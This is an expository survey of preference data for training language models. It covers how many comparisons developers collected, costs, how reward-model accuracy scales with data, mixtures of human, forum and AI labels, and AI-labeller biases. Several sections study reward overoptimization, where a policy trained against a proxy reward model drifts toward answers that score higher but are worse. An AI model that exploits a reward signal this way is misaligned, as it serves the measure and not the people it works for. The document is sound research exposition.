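Two comparisons can also differ greatly in how much text the labeller has to judge. Llama 2's answers averaged 234.1 tokens, so the two answers in each of Meta's comparisons come to about 468 tokens. Across the whole dataset that makes

$$1{,}418{,}091 \times 2 \times 234.1 \approx 0.66 \text{ billion tokens}$$

of judged answers. The labellers had more than this to read, because many choices came late in a conversation. With the prompt and any earlier turns included, the average example was 798.5 tokens long.

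OpenAI's summaries were much shorter, at about 35 tokens each by Meta's count, so its 64,832 comparisons contain about 4.6 million tokens of judged text. Meta collected about 22 times as many comparisons as OpenAI and nearly 150 times as much judged text.

Even Meta's collection is small compared with its pretraining data. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times the 0.66 billion in the judged answers. But preference data is expensive because of the labels, and Meta's collection has only 1.4 million of them.

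### What developers have stopped publishing

Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons it used for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks the preference data down only by percentage, although it gives a figure of about 7,000 prompts for human evaluation. Meta's model card says the fine-tuning data include "over 10M human-annotated examples". That could cover demonstrations as well as comparisons, and Wang and colleagues describe it in *HelpSteer2* as a combined figure for supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling. It is therefore not evidence of a sevenfold increase over Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons.

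One of the ten questions in Chalkidis's survey of six model families was how much human preference data each developer had collected. The latest documents in the survey date from August 2025, so it does not cover later disclosures.

| Model family | Volume of human preference data in the documents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Prompt counts for InstructGPT; none for GPT-4 or later models |
| Anthropic's Claude | About 160,000 comparisons from 2022; none for later models |
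| Google's Gemini | None |
| Meta's Llama | About 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2; no total for later models |
| Google's Gemma | None |
| Alibaba's Qwen | None in the detailed findings |

The survey's summary says Qwen2.5 used millions of preference pairs, but its detailed findings list no volume for any Qwen model. Without an exact figure or a clear statement of who labelled the pairs, Qwen does not belong in a table of human comparisons.

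Some later documents confirm that developers kept collecting preference data but don't give amounts. OpenAI said it had gathered additional labelled comparisons for GPT-4's reward models, and Anthropic said it had added some non-English human feedback for Claude 2. Chalkidis found that the most recent GPT and Claude documents did not explain whether or how the companies used human-collected data. Anthropic's was the only one of the six families with publicly released preference data. OpenAI's public comparisons came from projects before InstructGPT.

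Chalkidis thinks commercial secrecy may be part of the explanation, but gives more weight to three other causes: companies now write more about reasoning and new abilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on data generated or labelled by models. If the last is right, some of the missing totals are small. Yet Wang and colleagues noted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

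### What the data cost

Prices are even harder to find than totals. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) gives one of the few disclosed sums, $40,000 for a small dataset and its human evaluations. Experienced annotators wrote criticisms of summaries and their own ideal summaries, so the figure can't be converted into a price per comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, plus considerable time from the researchers to keep the quality up. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 hours, labellers spent an average of at least 1.85 minutes on each comparison, for summaries of only a few dozen words.

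Only estimates are available for commercial work. Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000 and says that larger ones vary widely. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he estimated in 2024 that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. He based this on the Llama 2 totals and on rumours, and the estimate may not include the cost of experiments and evaluation. If Meta had bought the same number of comparisons as for Llama 2, it would have paid $7 to $14 for each, but it may well have bought more at a lower price.

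For Llama 2, Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every example answer. It stopped collecting example answers at 27,540 because it found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote by hand. Thomas Scialom, who led this work on Llama 3, later said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences.

Lambert says developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in their final models, and he considers this a normal cost.

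## What additional comparisons improve

More comparisons can make a reward model better at predicting people's choices, improve the final language model, and delay overoptimization, the point at which a higher score from the reward model goes with worse answers. Researchers mostly report the reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the chosen answer higher in pairs it has not seen, because this is easy to measure. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better final model.

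### Accuracy rises slowly, mostly on clear-cut pairs

Meta's work on Llama 2 is the largest published test with human labels collected for the project. As weekly batches of comparisons came in, Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on all the data so far and tested them on comparisons held out from each batch. Larger reward models were more accurate for the same amount of data. Accuracy was still rising at the end, after more than a million comparisons, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that more labelling would help.

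Accuracy rises slowly, however. Bai and colleagues found that, in Anthropic's data, it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added about the same amount. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for a dataset of up to 65,000 examples. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds about 3.3 points, and the next 3.3 points would take another 448,000 comparisons.

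A reward model can learn only what the labels contain, and some labels contain very little information. Touvron and colleagues grouped comparisons by how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen answer and measured their reward models' accuracy on each group, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Safety reward model on safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs |
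|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The reward models did little better than chance on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to subjective judgements and small differences between the answers, and argue that accuracy on the clear-cut pairs matters most for the final model. The overall averages are a poor guide to progress because near-ties became more common as Llama 2 improved, which would lower the average even if the reward model were getting better at every kind of pair.

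Meta tried two margin terms in its reward model's loss. The larger one raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on near-ties stayed at about 54%. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew. Perhaps a reward model with enough examples learns to separate the clear cases without it.

Gains on held-out pairs from the same dataset may not carry over to other tests. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* varied the size of four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs, although larger reward models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank pairs correctly in chat, safety and reasoning, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. About 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, could be enough. The paper suggests that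 a dataset's composition may matter more than its size.

### Which judgements improve with millions of pairs

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied much larger amounts of data. It trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs derived from Stack Exchange votes, and tracked their loss on 12 test sets during training.

| What the reward model had to do | Examples | Effect of more data |
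|---|---|---|
| Spot a flawed answer that reads well | Inserted factual errors, off-topic answers | Loss fell at all three sizes |
| Pick the correct answer | Mathematics, code, factual questions | Loss fell steadily at 72 billion parameters; results were mixed at 7 billion; no improvement at 1.5 billion |
| Match someone's taste | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings, GPT-4's choices | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

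Length explains part of this pattern. Early in training, the reward model picked the better-voted answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With further training, accuracy stayed about the same when the better answer was longer and slowly rose when it was shorter. Much of the extra data therefore taught the model when a short answer is better. In a test, judges who like long answers give little credit for this improvement and may even penalise it.

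But length can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled tests, but neither improved with more training data. They suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the test judges also disagree about other qualities. If so, more votes from the same website would not remove that disagreement.

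The same researchers also trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three smaller datasets: NVIDIA's HelpSteer2; UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled; and RLHFlow, a larger public collection. HelpSteer2 has roughly 10,000 pairs of rated answers, but they got only about 7,000 comparisons from it, probably because many pairs had equal helpfulness scores. The figures below are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, except in the last row. The first five rows adjust for style.

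| Test | HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | RLHFlow, about 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| Academic knowledge | 70.2 | 72.4 | 79.0 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 83.1 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 | 69.6 | 60.5 |
| Arena Hard score after choosing the best of 64 answers | 88.5 | 89.2 | 90.4 |

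A model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted Chatbot Arena votes almost as well as one trained on a dataset 14 times its size. The model trained on RLHFlow did best on most tests but was about nine points worse on harmlessness. The datasets differ in their prompts and labellers as well as their size, so none of these gaps measures the effect of size alone.

Starting from the reward model trained on Stack Exchange helped most when the second dataset was small. It raised the mathematics score from 69.9 to 77.2 with HelpSteer2 and from 79.4 to 83.0 with RLHFlow. On Chatbot Arena votes, the gains were only 1.9 and 0.8 points, respectively. A developer with only a few thousand careful human comparisons could therefore use forum votes to partly compensate for the small dataset, mainly on questions with a correct answer.

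Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and found that adding unchecked pairs in bulk barely helped. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. When people and language models checked the labels first, scores kept rising as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

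The unchecked data seems to have done so little because many of its labels favoured the worse answer. When Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that had failed their checks and added those pairs back, the final 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

More careful human labeling also helped. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average score of 71.0 by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had guidance for each pair, and search engines and language models to help them check facts and code, raised it by 3.2 points.

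These are all tests of reward models, and even their results can conflict. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80.

### Why a better reward model may not give a better final model

Touvron and colleagues argued that, everything else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Ivison and colleagues tested this in 2024. They trained some reward models on 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs and others on 259,851 pairs from UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter language model with PPO, on the same prompts.

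They also tested the reward models by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. This leaves the language model unchanged.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Final model's average after PPO | Final model's score on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
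| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The two averages cover different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. With the smaller reward model, the mixture raised the RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the final model scored 0.6 points lower. A drop that small may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large gain.

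Both results can be true because RewardBench and the final tests measure different abilities. The biggest RewardBench improvement was in safety, from 52.2 to 85.9, but the language model already scored 91.8 on the final safety tests before preference training. A reward model that judged safety better therefore had little left to improve. Some of the final tests also measure factual knowledge, which preference training barely changed.

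The reward model's task is also harder during PPO. In RewardBench, it ranks fixed pairs of answers, many of them from different models. In PPO, it scores similar answers from a single policy, which is continually updated to earn higher scores. Best-of-16 sampling lies between the two because the answers come from one model, but that model isn't updated. The mixture still helped by 1.4 points in best-of-16 sampling, and the benefit disappeared only in PPO.

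A narrow choice of PPO prompts does not seem to be the reason. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts, the final average with the smaller mixture-trained reward model fell further, to 60.9.

The mixture changed the kind of data as well as the amount, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from 200,000 more pairs of UltraFeedback's quality. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy Stack Exchange pairs made the larger reward model worse at evaluating code. Meta, by contrast, collected its additional comparisons on answers from the latest version of the model it was training.

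Other work has also found only a weak link between the quality of the reward model and that of the policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that more data and more varied data improved the reward model, but that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training. Larger policies also gained less from a fixed reward model. Adding training prompts for the policy may not help either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model noticeably worse, and attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts.

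The strongest evidence that more comparisons can improve the final model comes from *WorldPM*. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, after first training one of them on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter language model, with a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The additional pairs raised the final model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on coding and from 61.2 to 66.2 on following instructions, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 on open-ended questions. This experiment used far more data than Ivison and colleagues did, a different language model and different tests, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

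The benefit also depends on who judges the answers. In another experiment, the 72-billion-parameter *WorldPM* model picked the best of 256 answers written by a smaller model. Scores on Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, improved until WorldPM had been trained on about 10 million pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to favour longer answers, peaked at 600,000 pairs.

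### Overoptimization and the amount of data

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how far a policy can be pushed before its answers get worse. Doing this with people would have taken too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

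The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly the errors of the proxy catch up. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is 1.25, at $d = 2.5$, and by $d = 5$ the entire gain has gone. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this peak would correspond to choosing among about 1,400 answers. If a better proxy reduced $\beta$ to 0.16, the peak would rise to 1.56 and come later.

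The fitted curve for PPO, $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, bends down more gradually. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal values of $d$ don't represent equal amounts of optimization in the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

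Gao and colleagues then varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data helped substantially. They found no simple formula for how the amount of data affects the results, although they had found one for proxy size.

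Their gold model was an idealised labeller that always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels contained none of the disagreement found in human data. Ivison and colleagues later looked for overoptimization in ordinary benchmark scores by running PPO for three passes over the prompts. Instruction following was best after half a pass, and grade-school mathematics after one, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout. Since GPT-4 judges that benchmark and had also labelled the reward model's training data, a policy could score well on it by learning GPT-4's preferences, even while other abilities declined.

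Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. In their theory, the largest possible improvement in true reward from $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$, is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The logarithm comes from a simple limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and if the labels say nothing about any other answer, a policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. It lies at most about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 comparisons, and 5.4 for a million.

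To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold labeller and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach with best-of-n sampling on new prompts, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 57.1% for one proportional to $M$. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 90% as much to the peak score as going from 3,000 to 30,000.

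An ordinary logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slowdown is more certain than its exact square-root form. The theory also assumes that answers are independent, but a useful reward model generalises from labelled answers to new ones. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

The slowdown persisted when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy enough to reverse about a third of the choices. They simulated the result of ideal training with a KL penalty, but did not train a policy or use human labels. If the formula holds for real training, a developer who doubles the number of comparisons should let the policy move only about 0.7 units of KL divergence further from its starting point.

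## How human, web and AI-labelled data are mixed

Human comparisons are expensive, and each additional batch improves a model less than the last. Developers therefore also take preference pairs from public websites, other language models and problems with checkable answers.

### Where the pairs come from

With paid annotators, a developer can choose the prompts, the instructions and the models whose answers people compare. Other sources offer less control but cost less or provide more pairs.

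On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two models and votes for one. According to *Chatbot Arena*, visitors had compared more than 50 models in over 100 languages by January 2024, although 77% of the conversations were in English. The site pairs closely matched models more often because it needs more votes to rank them, but this probably produces more near-ties in the training data. Longer conversations are also hard to use as training data, because the two models' conversations diverge after the first answer and the visitor votes on the whole exchange. When Ivison and colleagues turned these votes into preference pairs, they kept only single-turn conversations and dropped ties.

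Forum votes supply far more data, and nobody has to be paid, but a comment can also win votes for being early or funny.

When answers can be checked, preference pairs can be made without anyone's opinion. Ivison and colleagues made such pairs from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. For problems that the model had solved in one attempt and failed in another, they used a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The pairs reflect only correctness, so a clumsy solution with the right result is preferred to a clear one with a slip at the end.

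The remaining source is AI feedback, in which a language model compares or scores the answers.

### The mixtures behind Llama 2 and Llama 3

For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be unsafe. The two models used different data mixtures. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of data sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. Meta does not clearly state whether the added data matched the helpfulness data in size, so the exact proportions are unknown.

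Meta first used the public data to get its reward models working while its own labelling was under way. It kept the public data afterwards, although it could have dropped it because the reward models only had to judge Llama 2's answers. Meta saw no sign that the data did harm, and thought it might help the reward models judge unfamiliar answers and make their weaknesses harder to exploit.

Public data would have been a poor substitute for Meta's own. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the creators of a dataset of Reddit votes, picked the preferred comment in 75.7% of pairs from that dataset. It agreed with Meta's labellers on only 52.8% of helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would score 50%, while Meta's helpfulness model agreed with them on 63.2%.

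*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives each subject's share of the comparisons that Meta itself collected. The third column below shows those shares weighted by average example length. The last column shows each subject's share of the supervised fine-tuning examples, with two smaller categories making up the rest.

| Subject | Share of comparisons | Share of comparison text | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
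| General English | 81.99% | 78.7% | 52.66% |
| Coding | 6.93% | 10.8% | 14.89% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 6.5% | 3.01% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 4.0% | 21.19% |

Coding, reasoning and tools account for about 13% of the comparisons but 36% of the fine-tuning examples, probably because a computer can run code and check many results, while general questions more often need human judgement. Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for fine-tuning and tested many of them by running the code. It still wanted human opinions on code, and trained a specialist coding model to help collect them.

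### Fourteen datasets on one model

Meta did not publish a version of its final model trained on each source, so neither of its mixtures shows which source works best. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared sources by training the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO on each of 14 datasets. UltraFeedback counts as two of the 14 because it was scored in two ways. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories, and the table gives the average across all six.

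| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum voters | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| PRM800K | Checked answers | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Site visitors | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Site visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
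| AlpacaFarm, human | Annotators | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Orca pairs | AI | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
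| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | AI | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

A dataset's size was a poor guide to how much it improved the model. HH-RLHF has 17 times as many pairs as HelpSteer but gave almost the same average score, and half a million forum pairs added at most one point. The best datasets improved truthfulness and instruction following by more than eight points, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than one point.

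Models trained on Chatbot Arena votes have low averages entirely because of their safety scores. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the safety category, the model trained on the 2023 votes averages 52.2, compared with 49.8 for the SFT model and 51.1 for the model trained on HH-RLHF. These votes could therefore be useful in a mixture that teaches safety from other data.

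UltraFeedback's lead does not prove that AI labels are better than human ones, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it includes both human and GPT-4 preferences. Models trained on its GPT-4 preferences scored only 0.7 points higher than those trained on its human ones, with twice as many pairs. GPT-4 also judged two of the three instruction-following tests, which may have favoured models trained on its labels. Such a bias would not explain the improvement in truthfulness, which separate classifiers scored.

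These results are also from 2024, on a model built from Llama 2. Newer models are better fine-tuned before preference training begins, so the same pairs may improve them less.

### Scoring each quality separately

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. A developer can rank the answers by the overall score or by the average of the four ratings.

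An overall score and an average of separate scores can favour different answers. Suppose one answer scores 5, 2, 3 and 5, while another scores 4 on everything. A judge giving an overall score might prefer the first answer for its helpfulness and overlook its errors. Averaging gives the first answer 3.75 and the second 4, so the second ranks higher.

Ranking answers by the average of their separate ratings raised the Tülu 2 model's score from 60.3 to 61.0, with the same prompts and number of pairs. HelpSteer also has separate ratings, from people, which could explain how it matched the much larger HH-RLHF. This evidence is weaker because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

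Ivison and colleagues then split UltraFeedback into parts. Training on 10,000 pairs of answers from its strongest, middling or weakest models gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. The source of the prompts mattered more, with averages from 56.7 to 58.9, although those parts also varied in size. Different prompts improved different skills, and those from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, improved instruction following the most but lowered safety.

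### Newer mixtures and what filtering removes

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with newer models. They trained eight models with DPO on five public datasets and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The table shows the average scores of two of the models. UltraMix is the researchers' own selection from the five datasets.

| Training data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
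|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, about 270,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mixture, about 40,000 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraFeedback no longer leads, since TuluDPO, which overlaps with it substantially, outperformed it on all eight models. For Llama, the specialised dataset Code-Preference-Pairs raised the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered a science-reasoning score from 55.0 to 45.1.

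The researchers also checked the labels with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The other 20–30% of labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too and some pairs are near-ties. A second reward model gave similar overall results.

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues first removed duplicates and kept only pairs with a well-written prompt, a chosen answer that scored high enough and a label that matched the reward model's scores. The resulting 170,000 pairs slightly beat TuluDPO on average but did worse on coding and on following precise instructions. The filter had removed too many ordinary requests for information. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and finally 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. These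 3,000 pairs improved all eight models by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Meta had the same problem when it filtered coding examples for Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning. A strict quality filter lowered benchmark scores because it mostly removed examples with difficult prompts. To counter this, Meta revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

### How a language model labels pairs

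To get a label from a language model, a developer sends it the prompt, both answers and a description of what counts as good. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare summaries on six qualities, including accuracy and concision, and to give its reasoning before choosing A or B. In a related method, Constitutional AI, the developer writes principles for the model to apply.

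AI labels matched human ones in an early test on narrow tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained policies on each kind of label and asked people to judge the results. On summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In dialogues designed to test harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless with AI labels and 76% with human labels. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

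Training on a language model's preference labels can work as well as training on human labels, even when the two disagree on many individual pairs. In Meta's tests for Llama 2, GPT-4 agreed with the company's labellers on only 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons. Near-ties kept scores on this test low, and Meta's own reward model scored less than five percentage points higher than GPT-4.

### What AI labels copy from the labelling model

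A labelling model applies the same biases to every pair. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews studies in which AI judges favoured longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer came first. Developers can reduce these biases by showing each pair in both orders, correcting for length or using judges from several families. A panel works best when its members make different mistakes, because combining votes from judges that all favour long answers only makes the preference look more reliable.

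These practices also distort evaluation. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of "preference leakage", in which an AI judge favours models trained on data from a related model. On the study's measure, the effect averaged about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3–9% when one model generated the data and another from the same family judged the results.

In their own experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, which raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o's answers from 31.7% to 45.3%. When the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B did the labelling, the smaller model kept 62% of that gain, for a win rate of about 40%. Mistral 7B kept 82% of its gain when Mistral Large 2 replaced GPT-4o as the labeller. But GPT-4o was also the judge, so its advantage as a labeller may be partly leakage. In the runs it labelled, GPT-4o had also written a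 model answer to every prompt, so the gap may not come from the labels alone. Each result comes from a single run in 2024.

An open-weight labeller therefore appears good enough for much of this work, and using one frees developers from relying on a proprietary model. Its labels may also improve the model for reasons other than teaching it preferences. Tsai and colleagues describe an earlier study that found much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback arose because the model giving feedback was stronger than the one that wrote the fine-tuning examples. In that study, simply fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers worked better than the AI-feedback methods.

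### Sending only some pairs to people

If a model labels the easy pairs correctly, people can concentrate on the rest. But it is hard to find the model's mistakes without checking every label.

Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o label all the pairs, then train a reward model on those labels. Most of the labels are right, so the reward model learns the common patterns and gives a small or negative score gap to many of the pairs with wrong labels. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the pairs with the next-lowest gaps to people to label. It then trains a new reward model on data that repeats each human label four times and leaves out many doubtful AI labels. After several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, the latest reward model relabels the whole dataset.

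In each round, people label 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, using about 6% of the human labels, or some 9,700, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers then trained models on the relabelled data with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare those models' answers with the SFT model's. The table gives the win rates and includes a row for HH-RLHF's original labels.

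| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | OpenAI's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Targeted labelling clearly beat the same amount of labelling on random pairs. However, the "human" labels came from existing datasets, not new annotation, and the researchers had first reversed 25% of the HH-RLHF labels and 20% of the summary labels because a reward model disagreed with them. Labels that one reward model has made consistent are easier for another to learn, and real annotators would disagree more. With the original labels, human and GPT-4o labelling gave similar results, much as human and AI labelling had in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

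Liu and colleagues used new human judgements in a similar way to clean the 40 million pairs they had gathered. People verified a small set of pairs, which served as a test for a reward model. Wherever it was wrong or unsure, the system retrieved similar unverified pairs for language models to label. With $p$ as the probability that the reward model gave to the verified choice, it retrieved

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

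Each wrong prediction led to eight new pairs. A correct prediction led to three if $p = 0.7$ and one if $p = 0.95$. The language models received similar human-verified examples before labelling each pair, so one careful human judgement could guide many AI labels. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The resulting reward models then helped select and relabel the rest without further human work, leaving 26 million pairs.

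### Labellers with fewer than a billion parameters

A labeller need not be a large model if it first learns from people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 20–30% of the human labels in a dataset, then had them label the rest. A larger model learned from those labels with DPO, which gave each pair a weight of

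$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s$ is the small model's score for an answer. Two equal scores give a weight of 0, so the pair has no effect. A gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

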